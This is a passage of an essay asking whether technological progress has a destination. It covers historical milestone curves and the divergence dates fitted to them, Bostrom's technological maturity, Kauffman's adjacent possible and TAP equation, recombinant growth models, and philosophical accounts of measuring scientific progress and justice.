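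Elements and railways are also favourable cases for Modis, because physics limits the number of stable elements and Italy has limited land. Whether a chain of technologies has a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose the first new technology raises performance by 100%, the next by 50%, the next by 25%, and so on, halving each time. Performance will never reach five times its starting level. If the gains are instead 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, performance reaches 11 times its starting level after ten technologies and has no ceiling. After three technologies, the first chain has reached 3.75 times the starting level and the second has reached 4, so someone at that stage could not easily tell which chain they were on.

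### Bostrom's technological maturity

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a destination without fitting a curve. Its *technological completion conjecture* holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom later calls the resulting state *technological maturity*, meaning capabilities close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. Physical laws and available materials determine this maximum, so it exists even if nobody knows what the final technologies will be.

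Bostrom does not present the destination as a purpose. He avoids the word "progress" because greater technological capability may not make life better, and he notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

The argument does not depend on knowing which route research will take. If governments stop funding one line of research, scientists may reach the same capability through another, or general advances may make the neglected technology achievable with very little effort. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to predicting a traveller's position. It may be hard to guess where she will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. However, the traveller chose her destination before setting out, and no one has chosen one for technology, so the conjecture has to rely on the limits of physics and on people continuing to search.

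The conjecture does not depend on a known pace either. If 50 capabilities remain, obtaining one a year takes 50 years and obtaining one a century takes 5,000, but the result is the same. Acceleration is therefore neither a premise of the conjecture nor evidence for it. Pace matters only indirectly, because a slower process leaves more time for extinction or a permanent collapse to interrupt it.

The conjecture requires that people can reach each capability through feasible steps. Bostrom argues that needing many such steps only delays the result. A more serious obstacle would be a technology so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. He acknowledges that some possible technologies might remain out of reach even after unlimited effort, in which case the conjecture is false.

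Reaching a final state also requires a finite list of capabilities. If the list is infinite and people obtain one item every year, they will eventually obtain any given item, so the conjecture is true, but they will never have them all. Bostrom limits the conjecture to *important basic* capabilities, which may keep the list finite, but someone then has to decide which capabilities are important and basic.

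Even a finite list of possible technologies does not guarantee a destination if societies can lose what they have learned. Bostrom observes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. Technology has had a direction so far because each generation has usually kept most of what the previous one knew and added to it. Reaching technological maturity depends on that continuing, whatever the shape of the growth curve.

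### The Omega Point

Teilhard de Chardin held that evolution tends towards greater complexity and consciousness. He believed it would culminate in the *Omega Point*, where human minds unite with one another and with God. In his view, the Omega Point is both the last stage of evolution and its purpose, because earlier stages happen for its sake.

Bess argues that Kurzweil inherits this view of history. In both accounts, the universe develops like an acorn growing into an oak, and humanity's role is to fill matter with mind. Kurzweil's 2005 book supports the comparison. In it, he forecasts that intelligence will spread from Earth until it saturates the universe, and he describes evolution as moving towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, and so towards a conception of God.

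Bess objects that nobody could confirm or refute such a story without seeing the whole of history from outside. He adds that since the invention of nuclear weapons, a ruined planet has been as plausible a destiny as an intelligent universe. These are strong objections to a cosmic purpose, but they do not affect Kurzweil's model of computing, which assumes no purpose and makes claims about speed and cost that anyone can check.

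### Charts of historical milestones

Kurzweil's law does not imply a date at which the pace of change would become infinite, but one of his best-known charts does. It shows major events in the history of the universe, life and technology, with the intervals between them shrinking from billions of years to decades.

Modis compiled the list behind one version of the chart. He collected 302 events from various timelines, looked for dates where they clustered, and reduced them to 28 milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome. Modis acknowledges the list's weaknesses. One contributor supplied events without dates, so Modis added the dates himself, and another timeline consisted of his own guesses.

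Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, turned each interval into a rate by dividing one by its length in years. For Modis's list, starting with the origin of the Milky Way, the best fit is approximately

milestones per year = 2.05 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola with a divergence date of 2029. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate, compared with 28% for an exponential. Korotayev therefore thinks that Kurzweil misdescribed his own chart when he called the pattern exponential.

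The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently drawn up another list, of 20 turning points from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. He and Modis had no sources in common, and many of their events differ. Korotayev's best fit for Panov's list is 1.89/(2027 − t), which is almost the same curve. Korotayev had doubted the choice and dating of the events on both lists, but this agreement persuaded him to take the lists seriously.

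He does not expect infinitely fast change in the late 2020s. World population followed a similar curve but left it decades before the divergence date, and he thinks technological change has begun to slow in the same way. He interprets the date as a turning point in the middle of the process, roughly when acceleration turns into deceleration, which implies no final state.

### How choosing events can create a convergence

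A person who remembers recent events in more detail than ancient ones can produce the same curve from a history that never accelerated. Suppose one important event happens every year. An observer making a short list picks the events from 1,000 years ago, 100 years ago, 10 years ago and last year. The table shows this list for observers in two different years.

| Years before the observer | Date for an observer in 1500 | Date for an observer in 2000 | Years to the next event listed | Events per year |
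|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1000 | 900 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 | 90 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1490 | 1990 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1499 | 1999 | – | – |

On both lists, the rate in year t is exactly 1.11/(T − t), where T is the observer's own year, so the curve diverges at T. The observers in 1500 and 2000 each conclude that history is about to reach a singularity, although the true rate has been one event a year throughout.

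The numerator depends only on the spacing of the chosen events. It is 1.11 if each event is a tenth as far from the present as the one before, and 2 if each is half as far. Korotayev's values of 2.05 and 1.89 are therefore what one would expect from people who divide the past into periods that each begin about half as far back as the one before.

The objection also weakens the argument from independent lists. Modis and Panov used different sources and often chose different events, yet arrived at the same curve. The curve may describe the real history of the planet, or it may result from both men looking back from the same period, the first years of the twenty-first century.

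The long time span adds little to the precision of the divergence date. Nineteen of the 27 milestones in Korotayev's fit happened more than 10,000 years ago. Moving the divergence date from 2000 to 2029 changes their distance from it by less than 0.3%, so the choice between those dates depends almost entirely on a few recent events. The date also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation put the divergence in 2004.

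Lists made in earlier centuries would provide a better test. They should converge on roughly the same date as modern lists if the pattern is real, but on their authors' own time if it comes from selection. Korotayev mentions one early attempt, by the American historian Henry Adams in 1909. One version of Adams's calculation gave 1921, close to his own time, and another gave 2025. These results are too little evidence to decide the matter, and they show again how easily the calculated date changes.

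Kurzweil defends milestone charts in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, arguing that people can dispute the details and still find the same powerful trend. This is a reasonable answer to mistakes about individual dates, which might cancel out, but not to the selection objection, because a preference for recent events biases every list in the same direction. Modis raises this objection against his own work. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would remember either. He concedes that fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern.

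Acceleration may still be real, and measures such as population and computing speed per dollar support it without requiring anyone to choose milestones. The milestone charts add little to that evidence, and their forecasts are hard to check. Modis's exponential fit to the amount of change per milestone predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days, and infinite change within another year. That did not happen. His logistic fit puts the next milestone in 2033, but no one can check that date without first agreeing on what counts as a milestone.

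## The view that technology grows into an open space of possibilities

Bostrom's technological maturity is a final state only if the list of important capabilities is finite. People who see technology as open-ended doubt that the list is finite, because each invention gives inventors something new to build with. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman helped turn this idea into a model in which growth accelerates faster than a hyperbola, with no target or ceiling. Economists who start from the same idea often get steady exponential growth. The results differ because of how many combinations of inventions people can test and how rare the good ones are.

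### The adjacent possible

Kauffman's term *adjacent possible* refers to the designs that people can make in one step from existing ones. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the aeroplane, which combined gliders with internal combustion engines and so entered the adjacent possible only when both existed. Once people had aeroplanes, they could combine them with ships to make aircraft carriers.

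Each new item more than doubles the number of combinations. Suppose a workshop has five kinds of part. There are 26 ways to choose two or more of them. If someone adds a sixth, the original 26 combinations remain, adding the new part to each of them gives 26 more, and pairing it with each of the original five parts gives 5 more, for a total of 57. If enough combinations work, inventors open up possibilities faster than they use them.

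Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) write in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that what exists now enables later inventions but does not cause them. They add that the Space Shuttle was already in the adjacent possible when Robert Goddard was trying to build rockets in the early twentieth century. This stretches the idea, since the Shuttle also needed computers that nobody had yet invented. If one step can include decades of other inventions, the adjacent possible has no clear boundary, so a model of it has to define what counts as a step.

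### Possibilities that nobody can list

Kauffman also makes the stronger claim that nobody can list these possibilities in advance. One of his examples is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or prop up a window. No procedure can complete the list, because new uses depend on people's purposes and on objects that do not exist yet. For example, nobody in 1800 could have listed satellite navigation as a use for an accurate clock.

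In *Biocosmology*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) apply the claim to living things. They argue that nobody could derive today's plants and animals from the laws of physics, even with unlimited computing power, because evolution keeps creating new kinds of states for organisms to be in. They say their results are far from firmly established.

The claim is more plausible for uses than for combinations. A computer can quickly list all 1,048,555 combinations of two or more parts from a set of 20, but the list would not show which ones work or what anyone would want them for. Anyone who could describe a future invention in enough detail to build it would already have invented it.

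The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people make progress by guessing at explanations and criticising them. Every explanation can be improved, and good solutions create new problems. Antibiotics, for example, cured many infections but led to the problem of resistant bacteria. He also argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of physics allow. They can therefore keep solving problems without ever running out of them.

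On this argument, progress can continue without limit, but Deutsch thinks a society can halt it by suppressing criticism. He also accepts that particular quantities may have limits, since computers might reach a maximum speed while people go on finding new problems to solve with them. Deutsch and Bostrom could therefore both be right if there is a limit to basic capabilities but no end to new problems. They conflict only if the progress that continues forever includes something important enough to belong on Bostrom's list.

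### The TAP equation

Neither Kauffman's claim nor Deutsch's implies anything about speed. For that, Kauffman and his colleagues use the *TAP equation*, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it in a form equivalent to

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

where the sum Σ runs from i = 2 up to M(t).

M(t) is the number of different items that exist at step t. A fraction μ of them disappears in each step, as harness shops did after the car arrived, and the first term counts those that survive. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M. Five items form ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of five, which gives the workshop's 26 combinations. αᵢ is the share of combinations of size i that produce a working new item. It normally falls as i rises, because it is harder to make many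 things work together.

In the simplest case nothing disappears and every combination has the same chance of success, here 0.001. The number of new items in a step is then

0.001 × (2^M − M − 1)

Each of the M items can be included or left out, which gives 2^M selections. Removing the M selections with only one item and the one empty selection leaves 2^M − M − 1 combinations.

| Items | Combinations of two or more | New items per step | Average wait for the next item (steps) |
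|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 0.026 | 38 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 15 | 32,752 | 33 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 1,049 | 0.001 |

Someone who starts with five items waits 38 steps on average for a sixth, then 18 steps for a seventh, then 8, 4 and 2. If they can use each item as soon as it appears, the endless series of waits totals about 72 steps. Starting with ten items would cut the total to about two steps.

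The starting point and the strength of the feedback determine the divergence date, as they do for the hyperbola. The equation contains no final number of items and no description of any item worth reaching. The hyperbola is close to the special case in which only pairs can combine, since the number of combinations is then roughly M²/2. Allowing larger combinations makes growth accelerate faster.

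However, acceleration is not guaranteed. In the worked case with five items, if more than about 0.5% of items are lost per step, losses exceed additions and the collection shrinks to nothing. A smaller loss only delays the explosion. Steel and colleagues prove that when items appear at random and some are lost at random, the collection eventually either explodes or dies out.

### Whether the count really becomes infinite

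In the TAP equation as written, the count never becomes infinite, because each step adds a finite number of combinations. In the worked case, it starts at ten items and grows to about 11, 13, 22 and 3,285, and then to a number with nearly a thousand digits. If people can instead combine items the moment they appear, the count becomes infinite in about the time two steps take, when the step-by-step version has only reached 13.

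Researchers disagree about whether to trust the discrete or the continuous version. Cortês and colleagues regard the lack of divergence as an artefact of dividing time into steps, but Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) argue in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that real systems are discrete, so the infinity comes from treating them as continuous.

The disagreement comes from how the models treat time. Steel and colleagues count items in whole numbers, but their version still diverges because nothing limits how soon one invention can follow another. The TAP equation imposes a limit by proceeding in steps, since nobody can use a new item until the next step begins. A minimum delay, such as at least a month to build and test each invention, prevents the number of inventions from becoming infinite by any finite date, whether or not there is a final design.

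Bellina and colleagues try to show that a discrete model can forecast past the divergence date by applying one to Modis's list of historical milestones, for which their continuous curve diverges around 2058. The discrete model puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065. It also diverges, around 2103, although they conclude that it has no singularity. The step in the calculation shrinks because it equals the wait for the next milestone, and the waits are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about two-thirds of the one before. Waits that keep shrinking in this way add up to about 133 years from 1970, which gives the 2103 date.

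### Fitting the equation to history

Koppl and colleagues use the TAP equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people have modified and combined goods in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and this process is expected to produce slow growth followed by a sudden takeoff. On this account, Britain needed no special religion, institutions or genes, and the takeoff could have happened elsewhere or at another time. Rulers who seize inventions lower the success rate of new combinations, which delays the takeoff but does not prevent it.

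Koppl and colleagues fit the model to world output from AD 1 to 2015. It has nine parameters and allows combinations of at most four goods. In their graphs, simulated output follows the historical curve, but they give no measure of how close the match is. They also feed in historical population figures instead of calculating population within the model. Since population accounts for much of the rise in output, the fit is a weak test of the model's combinatorial part.

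The number of goods is also hard to take literally. The fitted model starts with 50 or 88 goods in AD 1. Steel and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, suggest that Mesopotamians had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 3,000 years before that. The variable M behaves like an index of technology that the modellers can scale to fit the data.

Bellina and colleagues fit five sets of data, using a different form of the equation for each kind.

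| Data | What combines | Divergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones | Any number of milestones | 2058, give or take 18 years |
| Panov's milestones | Any number of milestones | 2016, give or take 3 years |
| World population | Pairs of people | 2084 |
| World output | Output and population | 2048 |
| US patents | Technology codes | None |

Korotayev's dates for the two milestone lists were 2029 and 2027, so changing the fitting method moved one date 29 years later and the other 11 years earlier. The population curve implies growth of about 120 million people a year around 2020, but actual growth averaged about 75 million a year over the next three years.

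These fits also do not show that combination is the cause. In the population equation, births are proportional to the number of possible pairs of people, so doubling the population quadruples the births. Kremer derived the same hyperbola from the number of potential inventors, which is a more believable mechanism, and we cannot tell from the population data which mechanism is right. In the output equation, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output, which is close to what Roodman estimated using a model without combinations.

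The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses. The number of patents rose exponentially with the number of codes, as expected if inventors combine technologies, but the number of codes grew only linearly until 1980. Patents therefore grew exponentially over time and did not diverge. Combining technologies produces a singularity only if the resulting inventions can quickly be used in new combinations.

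Cortês and colleagues describe TAP as a family of equations that can be adapted to the case at hand. A modeller chooses the starting number of items, the loss rate, the maximum number of items in a combination and the success rate for combinations of each size. These choices greatly affect how fast the number of items grows. With two starting items and a success rate of 1%, it passes ten billion after 85 steps. Lowering the success rate to 0.01% increases this to 7,800 steps. With ten starting items and a success rate of 1%, it takes four steps.

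The shape of the early curve can be adjusted too. Cortês and colleagues let people improve single items at 1% a step and gave combinations a success rate of one in a million. Growth was almost perfectly exponential until about step 210, when there were around 17 items, and then it exploded with no earlier sign in the curve. They conclude that the timing of such an explosion is essentially impossible to predict until it has begun.

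The absence of a ceiling is also a modelling choice. When Andrecut (2023) adds one in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, growth still starts slowly and then suddenly accelerates, but it eventually levels off. If inventions also use up a resource that regrows, the boom can last, repeat in cycles or collapse, depending on how fast the resource regrows. A historical hockey-stick curve is consistent with all of these futures, and Koppl and colleagues sensibly limit themselves to explaining the past.

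### When people cannot test every combination

The TAP equation gives every combination a chance to succeed at every step, however many there are. With 58 items, there are about 290 million billion combinations. If each took a person one second to test, the whole human population, working without sleep, would need more than a year to test them all.

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman compares invention to a research station that crosses existing plant varieties to create new ones. He argues that the ultimate limit on growth is less the supply of potential ideas than people's ability to turn them into usable form.

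An essay on innovation, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, illustrates the change from one constraint to the other. It starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The larger stock of ideas forms more pairs in the next round, so growth speeds up. If each test costs $1 million, the entire 2020 output of the United States, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. After five rounds there are 1.6 million untested pairs, well within that limit, but one round later there are 153 million, about seven times the limit.

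From then on the budget determines how many ideas people test. Let s be the share of output Y that goes to research, c the cost of a test and α the success rate. The number of ideas, M, then grows at

dM/dt = α × sY/c

If output is proportional to the number of ideas, so that Y = yM with y constant, this becomes

dM/dt = (αsy/c) × M

which is exponential growth. The number of possible combinations has dropped out of the equation. Doubling the untested pairs from 153 million to 306 million would change nothing, because nobody can afford to test the extra ones.

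The result depends on a constant cost and a constant success rate. Growth can stop if combining ideas becomes steadily harder, and it can accelerate or even diverge if combining them becomes easier. Better search might make it easier. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, for example, reported that useless combinations never entered his mind. The essay also describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, in which researchers become worse at searching as knowledge accumulates, so progress slows. They argue that AI could help for a time but would eventually face too many combinations as well. Checking every combination is impossible, since just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, but a good search method may never need to check them all.

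### When good combinations are rare

The TAP equation counts new items, so a poor one adds as much to the total as a good one. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) instead measures progress by the best design found so far, because someone with a light bulb gains little from also having a candle.

In this model people have evaluated N ingredients and every recipe that can be made from them. Each ingredient is in or out of a recipe, so there are K = 2^N recipes. Each recipe's quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best one.

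Suppose the chance that a recipe is better than x is e^(−x), so that very good recipes are exponentially rare. Among K recipes, about K × e^(−x) are better than x. The best one lies roughly where this number falls to one:

x = ln K

Substituting K = 2^N gives

x = N × ln 2 ≈ 0.69N

Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the quality of the best one, because that quality grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes. With 10 ingredients there are 1,024 recipes, and the best has a quality of about 7. With 20 there are about a million recipes and the best has a quality of about 14, and with 40 there are about a trillion and the best has a quality of about 28.

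Productivity therefore grows as fast as the number of ingredients, which in Jones's model depends on the number of researchers. If the number of researchers rises by a constant percentage each year, the number of ingredients also does so in the long run, and productivity grows exponentially.

The rarity of good recipes would not prevent an explosion by itself. If every successful recipe immediately became a new ingredient, as in the TAP equation, N and 0.69N would both go to infinity on the same date. Jones allows ideas to serve as later ingredients, but people still have to evaluate them, which limits how fast N can grow. This limit and the rarity of good recipes together keep growth exponential.

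Jones also assumes that evaluating a new ingredient covers every recipe it makes possible, which is about a million recipes for the twenty-first ingredient. If each test costs money, as in Weitzman's model, and budgets grow exponentially, then the number of recipes tested, K, grows only exponentially. The best recipe improves with ln K, so it gains a fixed amount each year and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Technological progress could therefore slow down without running out of combinations.

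The rarity of good recipes also matters. In the next table, only the distribution of recipe quality changes. K = 2^N still holds, and the number of ingredients still grows by 2% a year.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Quality of the best recipe rises roughly with | Long-run productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (excellent recipes extremely rare) | ln N | A fixed amount a year, so a falling percentage |
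| Normal (the bell curve) | √N | 1% a year |
| Exponential | N | 2% a year |
| Lognormal (excellent recipes less rare) | e^√N | A percentage that keeps rising |

All four distributions allow recipes of unlimited quality, and in all four the number of recipes grows without end. Yet progress slows in one, is steady in two and accelerates in the other. An open space of designs is therefore compatible with almost any pace of progress, and even with a ceiling on quality. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, people can keep inventing new recipes forever, but none will be better than 1. Someone who says that technology is open-ended has to specify whether they mean that there will always be different designs or that there will always be better ones.

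### Forecasts about designs that nobody can list

A probability calculation normally starts from a complete set of outcomes, such as the six faces of a die, whose chances add up to one. If nobody can list the possibilities, it may seem that nobody can assign probabilities to them. Kauffman himself has drawn this conclusion about future inventions, but it is hard to reconcile with an equation that gives every combination a fixed chance of success.

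The best reply is that a forecaster can count inventions without naming them. The number that will appear next year must be zero or a positive whole number, so every possible count is known in advance. Insurers likewise forecast the number of house fires without listing every way a house can catch fire. In Steel and colleagues' version of TAP, the starting number of items and the success rates are enough to calculate the average time to the explosion and how much that time varies. In the worked case with five items, the average is 72 steps with a standard deviation of 43, and there is a 7% chance that nothing new appears in the first 100 steps.

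Jones's model supports a forecast about quality that requires even less information. Suppose people have tested 1,000 designs in random order and are about to test another. Any of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the best, so the new one has a 1 in 1,001 chance of setting a record. By the same reasoning, the next 1,000 designs have a 50% chance of including a new record. Calculating these chances doesn't require knowing what the designs are or how their quality is distributed.

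Both forecasts assume that the future resembles the past. The count requires stable success rates, and the record calculation requires that early and late designs are interchangeable. The second condition is doubtful for technology. Jones assumes a single fixed distribution for all recipes, past and future, but also explains that smartphones had to come after semiconductors because new ideas are ingredients for later ones. If designs that become available only late are systematically better than early ones, records would be more common than the formula implies. If inventors try the most promising ideas first, records would be less common.

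The objection is therefore right about specific inventions. In 1800 nobody could have given a sensible probability for satellite navigation, because nobody had thought of it. But the objection does not rule out forecasts of totals or rates, which can fail for the more ordinary reason that the growth process changes. Von Foerster and colleagues' population forecast failed for this reason, even though it was clear what they were counting.

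Forecasters can also ask when someone will first build a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's best. People could recognise such a battery without having foreseen its design, and past improvements provide some evidence about the date. The forecaster sets this target to ask the question, but the inventors' progress doesn't depend on the target.

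## Whether progress can be measured without a goal

Someone can build a battery that stores twice as much energy as today's best without having aimed for that figure. But calling the new battery better assumes that storing more energy is good, and a buyer who cared only about price might call it worse. Philosophers, writing mostly about science, disagree about what a judgement of progress requires. Some think progress must bring people closer to a goal, while others think it requires only a standard for comparing the new with the old.

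### Why progress seems to need a goal

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Progress* (2002), the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto separates progress from change. Calling a change progress goes beyond describing it, because it judges the result to be better by some criterion. A research paper can influence a whole field, for example, and still lead it in the wrong direction. Niiniluoto concludes that progress is always relative to a goal.

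Progress can be measured against a goal that has no endpoint. Someone who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki can measure success by their distance from the city. A pianist who wants to keep improving can compare this year's playing with last year's, without imagining a perfect pianist. Knowing how far is left is necessary only when the goal is to reach a particular place, such as San Francisco.

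Even if technology has a destination, measuring how far it has come can't show how far it has left to go. Flying 1,000 km from Helsinki, for example, takes a traveller about 900 km closer to San Francisco if they fly north, but about 900 km further away if they fly south. As Niiniluoto points out, the distance from the start determines the distance to the destination only if there is a single route between them.

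### Measuring distance from the truth

Truth is the obvious goal for science. Most past theories were false, however, so a useful measure has to give credit for replacing a false theory with one that is less wrong. Niiniluoto's measure is *truthlikeness*. It starts with a question and a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A theory may narrow the list to one answer or leave several open. Its score is

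truthlikeness = 1 − a × D_min − b × D_sum

D_min is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer the theory leaves open. D_sum is the sum of the distances from the truth to all the answers the theory leaves open, divided by the same sum for every answer on the list. The constants a and b determine how much each kind of error matters, and Niiniluoto finds that making a twice as large as b often gives sensible results.

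Suppose the question is how many planets orbit the Sun, the list runs from 0 to 20, and the true number is 8. The distance between two numbers is their difference divided by 20. With a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | D_min | D_sum | Truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 9 or 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Any number from 0 to 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
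| 20 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The answer "9" is false but scores much better than "any number from 0 to 20", which is true but useless. The table also includes an odd case that Niiniluoto describes. Someone who believes there are 9 or 20 planets learns, correctly, that there are 8 or 20. Only 20 fits both, so this true information lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.56, which is below the score for knowing nothing.

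Calculating any of these scores requires already knowing the true answer, so Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from estimated progress. A researcher can estimate a theory's score by calculating what it would be if each possible answer were true, then averaging the results, weighted by each answer's probability given the evidence. An astronomer who thinks there is a 90% chance of nine planets and a 10% chance of eight would give "9" an expected score of about 0.996 and "8" about 0.967. If there are actually eight, switching from "9" to "8" is real progress, but the astronomer would estimate it as a loss.

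The score also depends on language. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, so the right answer to how many planets orbit the Sun changed from nine to eight, although nothing had happened to Pluto. Niiniluoto accepts this and says that people have to translate rival theories into a common vocabulary before comparing them.

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thinks these difficulties rule out truth as a goal. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, argues that it is irrational to adopt a goal that we don't know how to achieve, couldn't recognise if we achieved it, and can't tell whether we are approaching. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* replies that people can rationally pursue an impossible goal if they can approach it, partly because the struggle may give them lasting self-respect. This may justify having such a goal,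 but it doesn't help anyone measure progress towards it. Niiniluoto gives a better answer, that reasonable indicators of progress are enough without a mechanical test. The estimate is only as good as the probabilities that go into it, though, and nobody can calculate it without being able to list the possible answers, as with distant future inventions.

Even this account does not require science to have a final state. Each question can have its own target, and answering one question can raise another. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom argues that science can progress without increasing in truthlikeness. He imagines physicists who have found the best possible theory of their field and go on using it to make new predictions. Niiniluoto replies that each prediction answers a new question, so a perfect theory would not end progress.

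### Progress away from a starting point

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn doubts that it helps to imagine one complete, true account of nature and measure science by how close it comes to that account. He suggests that science evolves from what people already know and not towards anything. He draws an analogy with Darwin's theory of evolution. Earlier theories had treated evolution as following a plan, and Kuhn thinks many of Darwin's readers were disturbed most by the absence of one. Natural selection could produce an eye from the organisms that happened to exist, without any goal.

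Kuhn measures scientific achievement by solved problems. Scientists will seldom adopt a new framework, or *paradigm*, unless it seems to solve a well-known problem that nothing else can solve and promises to keep most of the old paradigm's solutions. As a result, the number of solved problems tends to grow and the solutions become more precise. Science also loses some things, because scientists stop asking certain questions and split into narrower specialities.

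Kuhn admits that the people who judge whether a scientific revolution brought progress are not neutral. The judges are the winning side, who are unlikely to describe their victory as a step backwards. They also train the next generation, who learn to see the past as a straight line leading to the present. Scientists' own sense of progress is therefore weak evidence for it. To be convincing, a measure would have to be one the losing side could also accept.

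Laudan tries to measure progress by counting the problems a theory solves. A theory gains credit for each observed fact it explains, weighted by importance. It loses credit for facts that only its rivals can explain and for conceptual faults such as contradictions. A new theory can therefore count as progress even if it doesn't solve everything the old one did. Suppose the old theory solves 20 problems, and the new one solves 18 of those and 10 others. If all problems matter equally, the new theory scores higher, 28 to 20. But if the two lost problems are each six times as important as the rest, the old theory scores higher, 30 to 28.

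It is also unclear how to count solved problems. Newton's mechanics gives the position of Mars at every moment, which could be one solution or infinitely many. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (Koertge, 1981) raises this objection to Laudan's theory. Laudan replies that only facts someone has already observed count, so the number is always finite. But a thousand observations of Mars could still be one solved problem or a thousand. Laudan concedes that his theory needs clear rules for telling problems apart and for weighting them.

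Rival camps may disagree about what needs explaining. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, mostly saw no need to explain why some materials gain weight when they burn. The chemists who replaced phlogiston with oxygen had little interest in the older question of what makes something a metal. So each side could do better than the other on the problems it considered important.

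Koertge also tells a story about two inmates of a madhouse. One asks why he is Napoleon, and the other explains that he is the greatest person who ever lived, and so was Napoleon. The second inmate then asks why the first has no white horse, and the first answers that people hate him for his greatness and won't let him have one. By their own standards, the inmates have solved two problems. Laudan replies that people can usually tell which of the available methods is best and should judge theories by that method. This is sensible, but it means that counting solved problems requires a further standard for what qualifies as a solution.

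Truth is hard to leave out of that standard. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. The philosopher Alexander Bird objects that, for Kuhn and Laudan, a false theory that explained this imaginary fact would count as progress. To exclude that theory, one has to care whether goat's blood splits diamonds, but one does not need a complete true theory of diamonds, let alone of nature.

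In *Scientific Progress and the Search for Truth*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher contrasts "progress to" a destination with "progress from" the present, which consists in overcoming current difficulties and limits. A hospital that halves its rate of infection after surgery has made progress in the second sense, and its doctors don't need a description of perfect health to do so. Kitcher adds that philosophers should consider the role science plays in human life. Laudan's missing weights might come from that role, though people with different needs will choose different weights.

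Kitcher's account still includes goals, because a problem usually comes with some idea of what would solve it. The hospital's doctors want patients without infections, but they don't need a goal for medicine as a whole.

### Ranking two options without knowing the best

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a similar argument about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2008), where he objects to theories that begin by describing a perfectly just society. We can judge a Picasso against a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Similarly, the United States of 2008 would have been more just if its 40 million or more uninsured people had had medical insurance, even if all its other problems had remained.

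Sen also argues that a description of the ideal is not enough to rank the alternatives. Suppose a perfect society would have complete liberty and complete equality. One country falls short by 1 point on liberty and 4 on equality, and another by 3 on liberty and 1 on equality. If both matter equally, the second country is closer to the ideal, with a total shortfall of 4 points compared with 5 for the first. If liberty matters twice as much, the first is closer, with a weighted shortfall of 6 compared with 7. The ranking changes with the weights even though the ideal stays the same.

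Critics reply that people cannot make such comparisons without some idea of perfect justice. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that when people compare complicated cases, such as two welfare states, they rely on ideal principles such as equality of opportunity. Boot calls Sen's separation of perfect from comparative justice a fallacy.

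The critics are right that comparisons need principles, but those principles don't have to specify a final state. We can compare two mountains if we have a way of measuring height, even if we don't know which mountain is the highest. Likewise, someone can favour more equal opportunity without knowing what complete equality would look like or whether it is possible. The critics have a stronger case when principles conflict, because people may then need a broader picture of a good society to decide how much liberty to give up for more equality.

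A standard of better and worse does not guarantee that there is a best. Sen notes that comparing options in pairs is sure to identify a best one only if there are finitely many options, every pair can be ranked, and the rankings are consistent. For example, we can always tell which of two whole numbers is larger, but there are infinitely many of them and none is the largest.

### Improvements that go in circles or get stuck

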